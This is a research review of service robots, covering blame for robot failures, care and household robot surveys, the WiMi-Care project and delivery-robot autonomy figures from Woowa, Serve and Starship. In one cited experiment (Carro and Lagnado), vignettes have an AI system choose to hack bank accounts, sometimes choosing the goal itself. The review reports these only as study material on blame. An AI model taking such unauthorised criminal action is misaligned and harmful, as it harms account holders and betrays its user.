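When a service robot fails, customers can also blame the business that uses it. Leo and Huh (2020), in *Who gets the blame for service failures?*, found that people held a robot less responsible than a human employee for the same failure, apparently because they thought the robot had less control over the task. They held the firm more responsible when it had used a robot. Belanche and colleagues (2020), in *Robots or frontline employees?*, similarly found that customers attributed more responsibility to employees than to robots, and held the firm responsible when a robot was involved.

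These results could easily be consistent with the finding that people blame autonomous robots almost as much as humans, although they seem to contradict it. In Kim and Hinds's experiment, people could blame the robot, themselves or one another. A restaurant customer can also blame the company that bought the robot. The customer knows who charged for the meal but probably knows little about the robot's autonomy.

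A robot's behaviour after a mistake can also affect how much people like it. Stedtler and Leventi cite a study in which people preferred a robot that blamed itself to one that blamed them or the team. This preference is convenient for a company, since a robot's apology costs it almost nothing. But the robot can't pay for a spilled meal or change the software that caused the spill.

Stedtler and Leventi's paper makes a philosophical argument and reports no experiment. They worry that robots with a social identity, such as a female voice, lead people to expect apologies and repairs from the group the robot resembles. If a feminine robot keeps making mistakes and apologising, people might come to expect the same from women in similar jobs, and blame them more harshly when they refuse. Existing experiments support parts of this argument. In one, men preferred apologetic voice assistants with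 feminine voices to masculine ones, and interrupted the assistants more often than women did. In another, adolescents liked a female robot less when it expressed negative emotions but liked a male robot more.

There is also some evidence that people carry habits from robots over to humans. It is reasonable to suspect that a human worker gets more of the blame because of how a robot sounded, but none of the experiments that Stedtler and Leventi describe shows this last step. Researchers could test it by giving the same delivery robot different voices, having it fail, and asking customers how much they blame the woman or man who comes out to fix it.

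### Does more autonomy mean more blame for the machine?

Studies by Kim and Hinds and by Furlough and colleagues found that people blame a robot more when it is more autonomous. Stedtler and Leventi also cite a contrary study, in which participants held a human, computer or robot partner more responsible the less agency they thought it had. Agency here means the ability to regulate one's own reasoning and actions.

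Furlough and colleagues told people how autonomous the robot was, while the contrary finding depends on how much agency participants perceived, which can change after a failure. Someone whose partner has just ruined a task may conclude that the partner isn't very capable. Low perceived agency and high responsibility would then go together even if autonomy itself had no such effect.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied autonomy across three levels. Their experiments concern AI systems rather than service robots. About 160 people from Britain and the United States each read one of three stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. They rated the AI and its user separately, from 0 to 100.

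| Who chose what | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 47 | 87 |
| The user asked for money, and the AI chose the hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |

Participants blamed the AI much more when it chose the means, but no more than that when it also chose the goal. This could explain why only some experiments find an effect of autonomy, because the result may depend on which levels of autonomy they compare. A delivery robot that chooses its own way around a pedestrian might already get most of the blame that a far more autonomous robot would.

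However, the user who chose the hacking ordered a crime, while the user who only asked for money did nothing obviously wrong. The drop in the user's blame from 87 to 50 may therefore have as much to do with the user's innocence as with the AI's autonomy. Customers rarely do anything wrong when they order an ordinary robot delivery, so it would be more informative to have the customer order the same meal every time and vary only the robot's freedom.

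When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking, participants judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI, even when the two had done the same thing in different versions of the story. Autonomy therefore doesn't fully explain these judgments, and people seem to hold humans to a different standard. Adding the AI's developer to the story reduced the causal responsibility that participants assigned to the user, but not to the AI. Mentioning the maker of a delivery robot might similarly reduce the responsibility people assign to its remote operator, but not to the robot.

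Studies disagree on whether people blame humans or machines more. Carro and Lagnado cite studies of automated cars in which people blamed the system more than the human, and a study set on a farm in which people blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation for the same decision. In a moral dilemma, people blamed robots more than humans for failing to choose the option that served the greater good. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the automated driver got less of the blame than the human when the two shared a car and both made a mistake.

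An average across these studies would mean little because their settings differ so much. The results depend on whether the human also made a mistake, whether the people judging took part in the task or read about it, and whether they can blame a company. They also depend on how researchers ask the question. Participants can give both the robot and the operator 80 out of 100 on separate scales, but if they have to divide 100 points, giving more to the robot leaves fewer for everyone else.

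The best-supported expectation is probably that people blame a service robot more when they know it chose what to do, and less when they could obviously blame a company or a careless human instead. But the stories in these experiments state exactly who did what, which Carro and Lagnado did to avoid ambiguity. After a real collision, the pedestrian may not know who had control, and the company that holds the log may have a reason to describe its contents favourably.

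### When the machine cannot be at fault

Study participants can blame a robot, but under current American law an AI system can't be a defendant or pay damages. Nguyen and colleagues tested how learning this affects the way people assign blame. Their study also concerns generative AI rather than service robots. They recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors and gave each two of four stories, which were about a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. The participants divided fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself.

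Among the 190 participants in this part of the analysis, 36 percent gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. They did so more often in the two stories where the company had also contributed to the harm (37 and 40 percent of answers) than in the other two (10 and 16 percent). People who thought of everyday AI systems as more humanlike were at most slightly more likely to blame the AI.

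The researchers then told participants that the AI was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. One participant had first given 10 percent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. The same participant now gave the victim 25 percent, the company 30 and the user 45. The company would have had 55 percent if it had taken over the AI's share. Under a rule that deducts the victim's share of fault from the compensation, a victim with a $100,000 loss would get $75,000 instead of $90,000.

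Nguyen and colleagues call this blame leakage and relate it to the moral crumple zone. Assuming the company should have taken over all of the AI's share, leakage occurred in 73 percent of the answers in which people had blamed the AI. Some of these people only scaled up everyone else's percentages to fill the gap. After allowing for scaling, people still moved extra blame to the user, the victim or both in 27 percent of the answers. The lower figure is better evidence that people changed their minds about who was at fault, but scaling also costs the victim money.

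A sidewalk robot could produce the same pattern. Jurors who think the robot should have stopped might blame the pedestrian for looking at her phone once they learn that the robot can't be at fault. Nobody has shown this with robots, and a robot's physical presence or an easily identified operating company could change the result.

The percentages of fault that mock jurors assign differ from legal liability. A real jury hears evidence and lawyers' arguments and has to agree on a verdict, while these participants read a paragraph and answered alone. The court also decides, regardless of the jury's feelings, whether the company must answer for the machine's actions. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately left that question open, telling participants only that the AI could not bear fault. An instruction to add the AI's share to the company's might have prevented much of the leakage.

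The researchers also taught participants rules under which a small change in fault greatly changes the compensation, such as one that gives nothing to a victim who is even slightly at fault. A calculator showed the resulting compensation as participants typed their percentages. Few moved their percentages across a threshold that changed the outcome, and those who did gave reasons other than the money. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest allowing victims to recover all the compensation they are due from any company or user who deployed or used generative AI without reasonable care. A victim could then collect the full amount from the company even if the jury had moved some of the AI's blame to a user who can't pay. This would not restore money the victim lost because the jury had moved the blame to her.

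## Surveys and participatory studies of users and staff

Researchers use surveys to learn which tasks people would be willing to hand over to a machine, whereas experiments on blame start after the handover. Surveys are cheap and can cover robots that nobody sells yet, but most respondents have never lived or worked with one.

### Which household tasks people keep

In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) surveyed 21 people at an American university about a household robot. Participants were aged 18 to 34, and 18 of them were women. They watched a short video of the robot doing chores and then read about four versions of it. For each version, they answered six questions about their sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their consequences. The table shows the scores that the researchers' statistical model predicts on a five-point scale.

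| Who directs the robot | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|
| The user steers it | 3.4 |
| The user teaches it by demonstration, and it then works alone | 2.5 |
| The manufacturer programs it, and it works alone | 1.5 |
| A professional operator steers it remotely | 1.4 |

In the model, autonomy lowers a robot's score by 0.9 points if the user is in charge of it. If an outsider is in charge, autonomy makes almost no difference, because users feel about equally powerless whether a stranger programmed the robot or is operating it. Among users who trust the operator, the score for an operated robot rises to 2.6, about the same as for a robot they have taught themselves.

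Yang and colleagues conclude that people can keep a sense of control over an autonomous robot if they program it. This is plausible, but the robots' descriptions differed in more than programming. Participants read that they could use a controller to take over the robot they had taught, while the description of the fully autonomous robot mentioned no such option. Some of the one-point difference between the two robots may therefore come from the override, which a manufacturer could add without letting users program anything.

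The participants then ranked the four versions for eight tasks, but the researchers' analysis left out two that had confused participants. Participants mostly preferred one of the two autonomous robots for watering plants and fetching the mail while they were away. One would accept a remote operator for the plants only if the operator was "a plant person". More than a third raised worries about security or trust, such as a stranger seeing their parcels and address.

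When the robot had to feed the dog or play a board game with the participant's ill mother, participants' most common first choice was to steer it themselves. They disagreed on the second choice. Some preferred a remote operator to a robot they had taught, because a human would be better company or because it would be like hiring a pet sitter. Everyone who said they distrusted outside operators preferred the taught robot.

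Participants were most determined to keep control when the robot had to prepare a snack for a child with allergies or fetch medication after the user's surgery. They overwhelmingly ranked the robot they could steer themselves first and the fully autonomous one last. "I only trust myself here," one wrote. They also wanted to be more involved when a robot helped them than when a person did.

Survey participants can choose to keep control without doing the work of steering. A parent who steers a robot through making a snack has to give it full attention throughout, and someone recovering from surgery may be too drowsy to steer at all. A few participants ranked the steered robot lower because they doubted they could control it well. The study is also small, and the 43 percent who preferred the taught robot to the operator in the caregiving tasks were about nine people.

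Yang and colleagues recommend further work with physically disabled people, who may value control for different reasons. *Autonome Roboter für Assistenzfunktionen* (Tausch, Adolph and Jürgensohn, 2020), a collection of German research reports, includes a project in which people with paralysed arms and legs steer a robot that brings a cup to their mouths. Steering the robot lets them decide when to drink without needing another person's help.

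### What caregivers worry about

Caregivers may be held professionally responsible for what a robot does. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) showed videos of four care robots to 298 people who worked in healthcare or had ties to it, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. Participants rated each robot on a seven-point scale and said whether they expected to use it within the next one or two years.

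| Robot's task | Overall rating, US | Overall rating, Mexico and Chile | Intention to use, US | Intention to use, Mexico and Chile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering supplies | 5.8 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| Helping patients into bed | 5.5 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Measuring vital signs | 5.7 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Helping patients walk | 6.1 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 3.5 |

The walking aid, a robotic frame worn on the body, got the highest overall rating in both groups, but it was also the robot participants least expected to use. Caregivers in Mexico and Chile liked every robot more than the Americans did but expected to use each one less. A nurse may like a robot but not expect to use it because the hospital can't afford it. Londoño and colleagues also suggest this explanation, since the Mexican and Chilean participants often mentioned cost and unequal access.

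Participants could also describe risks in their own words. One imagined a robot taking the wrong drugs to the wrong room and asked, "Who takes the blame?" Another asked whether the nurse, the hospital or the manufacturer would be responsible if a robot malfunctioned while moving a patient. A third wanted hospitals to track deliveries and assign responsibility for mistakes.

Many participants wanted caregivers to oversee the robots and keep responsibility for decisions that affect patients' health. This protects patients only if the caregivers have time to check what the robot is doing. If they don't, they become a "moral crumple zone" and take on the blame for errors they had little chance to prevent. One participant pointed out that a robot that lifts patients still has to be watched, so on a busy ward it could take up time instead of saving it.

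Participants' worries varied with the task. They feared that a lifting robot would drop someone, and that nurses would forget how to take vital signs if a robot always did it. They generally welcomed the walking aid because it gave patients more independence. Many in both groups were sceptical about robots on psychiatric and children's wards, where patients might not understand what the machine was.

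When Americans wrote about fairness, they usually meant biased algorithms, while Mexicans and Chileans usually meant who could afford a robot. The written questions were optional, so the answers are better evidence of what caregivers worry about than of how many share each worry.

### Residents and staff want different help

Older people have been fairly open to robots for a long time. In *Mein Freund der Roboter* ("My friend the robot", 2011), Sibylle Meyer compared older people's reactions to several robots and uses. More than half approved of service robots. They were most positive about machines that did one limited household job on their own, such as vacuuming or wiping floors. They ranked health monitoring and fitness coaching in the middle, and humanoid robots for complex housework near the bottom.

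Meyer found that autonomy could make a robot more attractive because it could temporarily free people from constant dependence on human carers. The students in Yang and colleagues' survey mostly thought about control over the robot, while Meyer's participants also thought about how much control other people had over their lives. Meyer's participants were still deeply afraid of being shut in with a robot and forgotten by their families.

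Residents and staff in the same building may want a robot for different jobs. Broadbent and colleagues (2009) asked 30 residents and 30 caregivers at a home for older people what a robot should do, without showing them one. Residents prioritized calling the doctor by phone or video, reminders to take medication and help getting out of a chair. Staff preferred a robot that would remind residents of their daily routine, remind them to drink water and escort them to meals.

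The residents mostly chose help they would otherwise have to wait for, and the staff chose tasks that recur on every shift. Both choices are reasonable, but a robot that escorts people to meals does little for a resident who can't get out of her chair. If a manager asks only the staff, the home could buy a robot that makes the home's routine smoother without giving residents any more say in their day.

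### Participatory assessment

In a survey, people can choose only among the robots and tasks a researcher has thought of. Participatory assessment lets users and workers help shape the robot and its task while both can still change. The approach grew out of Scandinavian projects in the 1970s and 1980s, in which researchers and trade unions gave workers a say in new workplace systems. More recent versions include *Situated Participatory Design* (2023), a method for designing a robot's behaviour with older adults in the place where they would use it.

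Citizens who don't expect to use a robot can also take part. The Bürger:innenkonferenz's *Erklärung Potsdamer Bürgerinnen und Bürger zur Robotik in der Altenpflege* (2024) is a declaration on robots in elder care by residents of Potsdam, who met over three weekends. A university medical-ethics group organised the conference, and the German health ministry paid for it. Participants in such a conference have time to learn about a subject and debate it, so their views may be better informed than survey answers, but they are not a measure of public opinion.

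### WiMi-Care

The German project WiMi-Care (2008 to 2011) shows the effects and limits of participation. It adapted two existing robots for a care home. Casero, a driverless transport vehicle, carried laundry, and Care-O-bot 3, a research prototype with an arm and a tray, served drinks. *Vorstellung des Projekts WiMi-Care* (Compagna, 2011) names the home as Parkheim Berg and lists the partners as two robot developers, a design company and the University of Duisburg-Essen.

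Researchers first observed work in the home and talked to staff and residents. Designers then drew possible uses as comic strips, as Compagna, Derpmann and colleagues (2010) describe in *Pilotanwendungen*, a summary of the project. The developers checked whether each idea was technically possible, the designers changed the drawings, and the users commented again. They repeated these steps until nobody needed further changes, and technical development began only after that.

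The process produced four tasks. Casero would transport goods and patrol the corridors at night to look for residents who had fallen. Care-O-bot would serve drinks and offer games and music. In *Fazit* (2011), Jacobs and Graf, who helped develop Care-O-bot, describe two tests of five days each in the home, though later accounts often say that the robots spent 14 days there.

The robot Casero was meant to spare carers from hauling laundry, rubbish bags and crates of drinks. According to the WiMi-Care project poster *Assistenz im Alter*, carers would still load the containers and order each trip by smartphone or computer, and the robot would do the driving. Carers would still decide what went where and when, and the robot would mainly take over the walking and pushing.

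*Pilotanwendungen*, an earlier paper with the same main title (Compagna, Derpmann and colleagues, 2010), describes the first test, in May 2010, in which Casero kept to fixed lanes and drove at a constant speed. Staff, residents and visitors could predict where it would go, so it didn't bother them. But staff were used to leaving a laundry container in the corridor while they went from room to room, and Casero had to wait until they moved it. The team decided to let the robot change lanes in the next test so that staff could keep their routine.

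Care-O-bot could drive freely around obstacles, but it changed course so often that people couldn't tell where it was going. This irritated them and made it harder to plan their own movements. Staff said that the robot would have to be much faster and more independent to save them any work.

Casero's benefit to staff was mostly a forecast. Staff and managers could easily imagine it saving them work, and Compagna and colleagues cite a separate study in which qualified nurses spent up to 20 percent of their time, sometimes more, on tasks other than care. However, carers did not operate the robots themselves in the first test. *WiMi-Care*, a project page from the Fraunhofer institute behind Care-O-bot, says that the trials verified the benefit to staff, but two short tests are too little evidence for that conclusion.

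Care-O-bot's developers also stayed close to it throughout the first test, so nobody saw how it would work on an ordinary day. Casero's developers let their robot drive through the ward alone for several hours and watched people's reactions without being noticed. This was more realistic, but people who didn't know they were part of a test had little chance to object.

In the second test, Care-O-bot carried out complete jobs. It filled a cup, used its cameras to find residents who had not drunk enough, offered them the water and recorded what they drank. Jacobs and Graf report that staff now expected both the drinks service and the games to save them work, but only if they could rely on the robot completely.

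This condition was reasonable because in poor light the robot sometimes failed to recognise residents or mistook one for another. If it recorded a drink under the wrong name, a carer who trusted the record might overlook a thirsty resident. To be safe, the carer would have to keep track of drinks herself, although the robot was supposed to take over that work.

Many residents were happy to interact with the robot, and those with mild dementia were unusually relaxed about it. Several played a memory game on its screen with an occupational therapist. One learned to play alone and encouraged another to try, and a third said she hadn't had such a lovely day in a long time.

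In the first test, residents often took the cup but didn't drink. The developers then made the robot ask more often and more insistently, and in the second test it almost always persuaded people to drink. Jacobs and Graf count this as a sign of high acceptance. Drinking more may well have been good for the residents' health, but their giving in to a persistent robot is weak evidence that they wanted it there, particularly if a refusal is supposed to work as a veto.

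The residents' opinions are harder to establish. In a 2011 paper on the project, Compagna and colleagues wrote that residents never commented seriously, in interviews or discussions, on the possible use of new technology in their home. Perhaps they didn't believe the robots would ever come, had no strong opinion, or found interviews a poor way to express one. Staff had much more influence on the result.

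The project had also committed to developing two robots, Casero and Care-O-bot, before anyone drew a comic strip. Users could help choose the robots' tasks, but no scenario allowed a resident to say that they would have preferred another carer on the night shift. In *The limits of participatory technology development*, Compagna and Kohlbacher (2015) later examined a three-year care-robot project that used the same scenario method. They argue for a strictly bottom-up approach and see particular difficulties when a method such as scenarios mediates between users and developers.

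### Service employees as a neglected group

The WiMi-Care researchers consulted staff more than residents, but researchers in hotels, shops and restaurants have often consulted customers more than staff. Dobrosovestnova, Hannibal and Reinboth (2021) argue in *Service robots for affective labor* that service employees are under-represented in research on professional service robots. Most studies measure whether people trust a robot, feel comfortable with it or accept it, and they rarely examine how it affects the job of the person working beside it.

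Part of that job is what the sociologist Arlie Hochschild called emotional labour, which means managing one's own feelings to meet the demands of paid work, as a receptionist does when staying friendly with an angry guest. A robot has only a narrow range of responses, so when it misunderstands a guest, the receptionist may have to calm the guest as well as solve the problem. A study that asks only guests could miss this work entirely, because a good receptionist doesn't let the effort show.

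Dobrosovestnova and colleagues give the example of the Henn-na hotel in Japan. Its managers wanted robots to free employees to focus on guests, but the employees had to maintain the robots and manage guests' dealings with them. They also cite a restaurant study in which staff did spend more time with customers. The paper is a theoretical argument and doesn't show which result is more common.

One proposal is to combine value-sensitive design with participatory design. Value-sensitive design starts by identifying what matters to the people affected, such as dignity or control over the pace of work, and turns those values into requirements for the technology. But there is little research on what service employees value in a robot, and designers may guess wrong. Participatory design would let employees explain this themselves and help decide what the robot does.

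Employees could also conclude that technology isn't the problem. If receptionists say that the evening shift needs another colleague, Dobrosovestnova and colleagues would treat this as a legitimate result of the design process, but a hotel that has already ordered its robots probably would not. The method gives workers more influence only if they take part before the purchase and management is prepared to let them reject the robots.

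### From stated preferences to use

Stated preferences are probably more useful for finding out why people would refuse a robot than for predicting how many will use one. The American students and the caregivers both worried about robots that handle medication, although they answered different questions in different settings. Makers should take that worry seriously. But the caregivers rated the robots highly and reported a much lower intention to use them, so approval may be a poor predictor of adoption.

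Preferences can also change with experience or information. *Improved Knowledge Changes the Mindset* (Johansson-Pajala, Thommes and colleagues, 2019), a study of older adults in Finland, Germany and Sweden, reports such a change in how people see care robots. Better-informed answers are more useful, but their value depends heavily on who provides the information, because a manufacturer's demonstration is unlikely to show errors such as a robot mistaking one resident for another.

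None of these studies represents the general public. People with dementia are especially hard to include because a questionnaire is of little use with someone who can't remember the robot. Researchers can instead observe on several days whether the person approaches the robot, turns away or becomes distressed. WiMi-Care suggests that this is possible, at least with mild dementia. However, someone who finds a robot pleasant for the first week can find it annoying after a month.

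Bystanders have even less say. A visitor in a hospital corridor or a wheelchair user on the sidewalk hasn't ordered anything, so a survey of customers or staff will miss them. Yet some robots are designed to rely on their help. One project in Tausch and colleagues' collection develops robots that get people nearby to help them use lifts and enter rooms. Its designers need to know whether people are willing to help once and whether they remain willing when the robot asks every morning.

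Remote operators appear in Yang and colleagues' survey only as strangers whom users may or may not trust. Operators could say how many homes one person can look after, which requests make them uncomfortable and whether they can refuse them. Users might also rank the remotely operated robot differently if they knew how many other homes the operator was watching at the same time.

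## Field studies and operating data on delivery robots

Delivery companies know how many robots each remote operator oversees and how often the robots need help, but they publish few of these figures, mostly in announcements about their progress. Researchers who follow the robots on foot see more of the people involved, but only for a few days and on a few streets. Both kinds of evidence exist for Seoul, and they give very different impressions of how much human work a robot delivery takes.

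### One operator for twenty robots

Woowa Brothers operates the South Korean food delivery platform Baemin and builds its own delivery robot, Dilly. Since February 2025, the robots have delivered groceries from the company's B Mart store in Nonhyeon-dong, in Seoul's Gangnam District. In December 2026, Woowa announced that the robots had covered 99.2 percent of their distance without human intervention. The table gives other figures from the announcement, as reported in Lee's *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (2026).

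| | At launch | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 4 | More than 20 |
| Delivery radius | 1.5 km | About 2.5 km |
| Autonomous distance per month | 56 km | More than 7,000 km |
| Robots per remote operator | 2 or 3 | More than 20 |
| Remote interventions per delivery | Baseline | About one-eighth of the baseline |

The operator figures also appear in Edaily's *배민 로봇 딜리 상용화 2년, 배달 거리 늘고 시간 줄었다* (2026) and Lim's *Baemin's delivery robots go 7,000 km a month on their own* (2026). 변's *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다* (2026) adds that one operator already had more than ten robots in April 2026. But all these reports rely on Woowa, so their agreement doesn't make the figures more certain. Lee reports the drop in interventions, and Rojas repeats it. The drop is at least consistent with the other figures, because if each delivery needs an eighth of the help, an operator who could manage two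 or three robots should be able to manage 16 to 24, provided each robot makes as many deliveries as before.

At launch, operators had to watch their two or three robots on a screen all the time, according to 변. The monitoring system now gives them a task only when a robot needs help. Each operator can therefore handle more robots partly because the robots need less help and partly because operators no longer watch them continuously. Without continuous watching, operators can more easily miss mistakes that trigger no alert, as apparently happened in Tallinn.

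An operator who looks after 20 robots has only some of them on the road at any moment. Seven thousand kilometres a month is about 12 kilometres per robot per day, and the service runs 14 hours a day. If a robot averages 5 kilometres an hour including stops, it is out for less than two and a half hours a day, so on average only three or four of the 20 are out at once. More will be out at busy times, but the number of robots per operator is a poor guide to how many the operator has to deal with at once.

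Idle robots also raise the operator cost per delivery. If one operator is on duty for the whole fleet and the average round trip is three kilometres, the robots make about 78 deliveries a day, and each delivery takes up 11 minutes of the operator's paid time. In the cost estimate based on CostNav, where 20 robots were always busy with 22-minute deliveries, each delivery took up about one minute. The assumed trip length could easily be wrong, but the example shows why a company can have many robots per operator and still spend a lot on operators per delivery.

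### What a share of distance hides

The remaining 0.8 percent of 7,000 kilometres is 56 kilometres a month, the same distance the whole fleet drove by itself in its first month. The 56 kilometres works out to roughly 90 metres a day for each of the 20 robots.

Those 90 metres could be a single detour around roadworks or 90 separate one-metre moves by an operator. Distance also doesn't measure how long the help takes. An operator who studies the camera images for three minutes and then tells the robot to carry on may add nothing to the distance. Distance doesn't measure risk either. Driving 90 metres along an empty sidewalk is harmless, but the same distance is enough for six crossings of a 15-metre road.

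An average over all roads mostly reflects the busiest ones. At a conference in October 2026, Woowa's engineers said that about 82 percent of the footage their robots had collected came from the busiest 10 percent of roads, according to 류 (2026), in *배민 배달로봇 '딜리', AI로 골목길 배우고 가상도로서 실력 검증*. If the robots' distance was distributed in the same way, the other roads made up only 18 percent of it. People could then have been involved in one of every 23 metres on those roads, and none on the busiest ones, and the robots would still have covered 99.2 percent of the total distance without human involvement. Woowa has since begun to favour alleys and unexpected situations when it collects data, which raised the share of roads it has data for from 13.7 to 28.2 percent.

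Longer trips can also raise the autonomous share. A robot that needs help for ten metres at the customer's entrance is 99 percent autonomous on a one-kilometre trip and 99.5 percent on a two-kilometre trip. Woowa's delivery radius has grown by a kilometre since launch, so longer trips may explain some of the improvement.

Interventions per delivery are a better measure because they count each time an operator steps in, but a drop to one-eighth could mean from eight to one or from 0.8 to 0.1. The drop also doesn't show whether operators now step in more or less often in total. Woowa's autonomous distance has grown 125-fold since the first month, and the distance per order has grown by 17 percent since March 2025, so the number of deliveries may have grown about a hundredfold. With one-eighth as many interventions per delivery, operators would be stepping in about 13 times as often as at launch.

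A later starting point gives the opposite result. Orders in June 2026 were about 240 percent higher than a year earlier, according to *장마철에도 25분만에 '띵동'…로봇, 배달시장 '게임체인저' 부상* (전, 2026). If the whole drop in interventions per delivery had happened in that year, total interventions would have fallen by more than half.

The delivery times are also hard to interpret. Between March 2025 and October 2026, the average distance per order rose by 17 percent, while the time from dispatch to pickup fell by 17 percent. Woowa credits its new monitoring system. But Ko (2026) reports in *Woowa Brothers unveils smarter, faster delivery robot* that the company also introduced a lighter robot in August 2026, with a top speed of 15 kilometres an hour. Certification rules had limited the heavier model to 10. The higher speed may account for some of the time saved.

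### Staged autonomy in two other districts

Cheon and Shin followed other companies' robots in a central business district and in a newer residential and office district on the edge of Seoul. Field operators walked behind the robots and hid from customers. This is Cheon and Shin's main example of "staged autonomy", in which technology is made to look self-sufficient but depends on hidden human work.

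Besides hiding people, the staging included pointing the robots' "eyes" at the stream of pedestrians and surrounding the docking stations with flags and large "autonomous driving" signs. After the lunchtime deliveries, operators photographed the robots' mileage screens for internal reports and perhaps for publicity. These photographs showed how far each robot had gone but not the people who had walked behind it.

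A building manager told Cheon and Shin that when he saw a young man following a robot, he concluded that it was a "test day". This suggests that the robots may sometimes have gone out without an operator following them. But the operators were trying not to be noticed, so he may have missed them on other days.

Cheon and Shin's companion paper, *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2025), describes how they carried out what appears to be the same fieldwork. They spent a week in each district, on weekdays from about 8:30 a.m. to 5 p.m. First they ordered food and followed it from the docking station to the pickup point. Then they waited near the docking stations, walked along with each robot that set out, and talked to the people it encountered. For instance, they interviewed a woman handing out leaflets while the robot waited at a long red light.

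In the business district, the service covered an area smaller than a football pitch, with five shops in an indoor mall and six pickup points across a junction. An indoor robot carried the food from the shop to a meeting point. An employee of the robot company then moved the food to an outdoor robot, which drove the last stretch while an employee watched from a distance. Someone who saw only the outdoor robot would not have known about the manual transfer.

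The other district had ten shops and 31 pickup points, and shop staff loaded the robots. They worried about the food because hot and cold items in the same compartment both ended up lukewarm.

Some staff still preferred the robots to riders. One restaurant employee, tired of dealing with people all day, was glad not to deal with riders as well. An owner felt uneasy watching riders wait for orders when they were short of time. The owners who agreed to take part, and who did not necessarily have to load the robots themselves, also had other reasons. A salad shop owner valued the publicity and pointed out that the service was free. Another owner found it hard to refuse because the robot company's employees had eaten at the shop since it opened.

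People unconnected to the service also helped. A cargo driver knew that two robots came by together at lunchtime and moved his cart aside for them. Other street workers cleared obstacles in advance, and pedestrians stepped out of the way. Each act takes a few seconds, and a company's intervention log probably doesn't record any of them. Rojas also cites a study of online videos in which seven pedestrians pushed a stuck robot. Such videos can't show how often strangers help, because people are more likely to post a video of a stuck robot than of one that drives past.

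### Why the accounts differ

Timing probably explains much of the difference in how many people accompanied the robots. The fieldwork is at least a year older than Woowa's December 2026 figures and may predate the launch of Woowa's service. In 2021, staff from Woowa's control centre also accompanied an earlier Dilly robot in the city of Suwon, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Oh? Dilly is coming!*, and in 2025 each operator could manage only two or three robots. The street workers' opinions may also be out of date. One rider assumed that robots couldn't work in the rain, but Woowa's robots kept their average delivery time at around 25 minutes during the rainy season of July 2026, according to 전.

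The sites also differ in purpose and size. The two districts were showcases, which is a reason to pay people to follow the robots even if the robots seldom need them. Woowa's robots serve a much larger area. A full circle with a radius of 2.5 kilometres would be about 100 times the size of the residential district's service area, and following every robot on foot would be very expensive.

The most important difference for shops is that Woowa's robots collect orders from the company's own store. The people who load them are presumably Woowa employees rather than independent café owners, so the company's figures can't show that the burden on shops has gone away. In an interview in 전's *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다* (2026), Kim Byung-oh, the head of Woowa's robotics lab, said that robots wouldn't be a good service for restaurants if they gave the owners new work, and that Woowa was testing this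 internally.

The remaining difference comes from method, so newer robots won't remove it. Woowa counts how often its remote operators intervene. Cheon and Shin looked at everyone around the robot but didn't count interventions or measure how long they took. A robot could complete a trip without any remote help while a shop assistant loaded it, a courier moved a cart and a dozen pedestrians stepped aside. Both Woowa's record of a trip without intervention and the researchers' description of a delivery that depended on many people would be correct.

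Neither source is neutral. Woowa wants to expand its service and chose which figures to announce. Cheon and Shin set out to study the human work behind robots, and their two weeks of weekday observation can show that such work exists but not how common it is. The size of the fleet is also uncertain. The companion paper reports six to eight robots at the docking stations in the residential district, while the later paper reports more than 20 there. Any estimate of staff per robot depends heavily on which number is right.

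### Figures from Serve and Starship

Serve Robotics has more than 2,000 robots in 150 American cities, according to Rojas. In December 2026, the company announced that new navigation software had reduced supervisor interventions by a third and raised the robots' speed by more than 50 percent in difficult, crowded places. The software replaces hand-written rules with a single learned model.

A one-third reduction is hard to assess without knowing what Serve counted. If it counted interventions per kilometre, part of the reduction could come from speed alone. A robot that drives 50 percent faster and needs help just as often per hour needs a third less help per kilometre. But the speed increase applied only to crowded places, so it wouldn't explain a reduction across the whole fleet. The outlet BTW Media noted that there was no public figure for how often Serve's commercial deliveries needed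 remote assistance.

A lower intervention rate isn't always an improvement. A company could achieve one by making its robots ask for help less readily, but the robots might then go without help they need. In *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice* (2026), Serve's head of safety, Jake Streeter, writes that safe delivery requires "thoughtful operations and oversight" as well as capable technology.

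Starship has the largest record of completed deliveries among these companies. According to 전's interview article, it has made more than 10 million deliveries and runs over 3,000 robots in about 300 areas across eight countries. This is good evidence that sidewalk robots can deliver on a large scale, but little evidence of how much human help they need. The total would be the same even if operators had intervened in one delivery in 20, or about half a million times. It also includes Starship's early years, when each robot needed far more staff than it does now.

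Woowa reports a share of distance, Serve a change in interventions and Starship a number of deliveries. These measures can't be converted into one another without more data from the companies, so they don't show which company's robots need the least help.

### Which work disappeared and which moved

The clearest saving comes when a robot takes an order that a rider would have carried, because nobody has to ride to the shop, wait there and ride on to the customer. Kim expects robots mainly to take orders that riders avoid, such as those in bad weather, rather than replace riders. If he is right, some robot deliveries save riders no work, because without the robot the customer would have waited longer or received nothing.

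Woowa's staff have largely stopped watching robots continuously, and they also walk behind them less. After every software update, staff used to accompany a robot through five days of street tests. According to 류, engineers now test the software for two days in a simulated city, then for three days on the street. Software runs the simulation every night and looks for the code change that caused an error, while a person makes the final decision.

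Helping robots remotely has become a separate job. Kim expects the service to make a profit once Woowa has 2,000 to 3,000 robots across the country. At 20 robots per operator, a fleet that size would need 100 to 150 operators on duty at once. If the robots kept running 14 hours a day, seven days a week, Woowa would need about 250 to 370 full-time operators, plus people to charge, clean and repair the robots.

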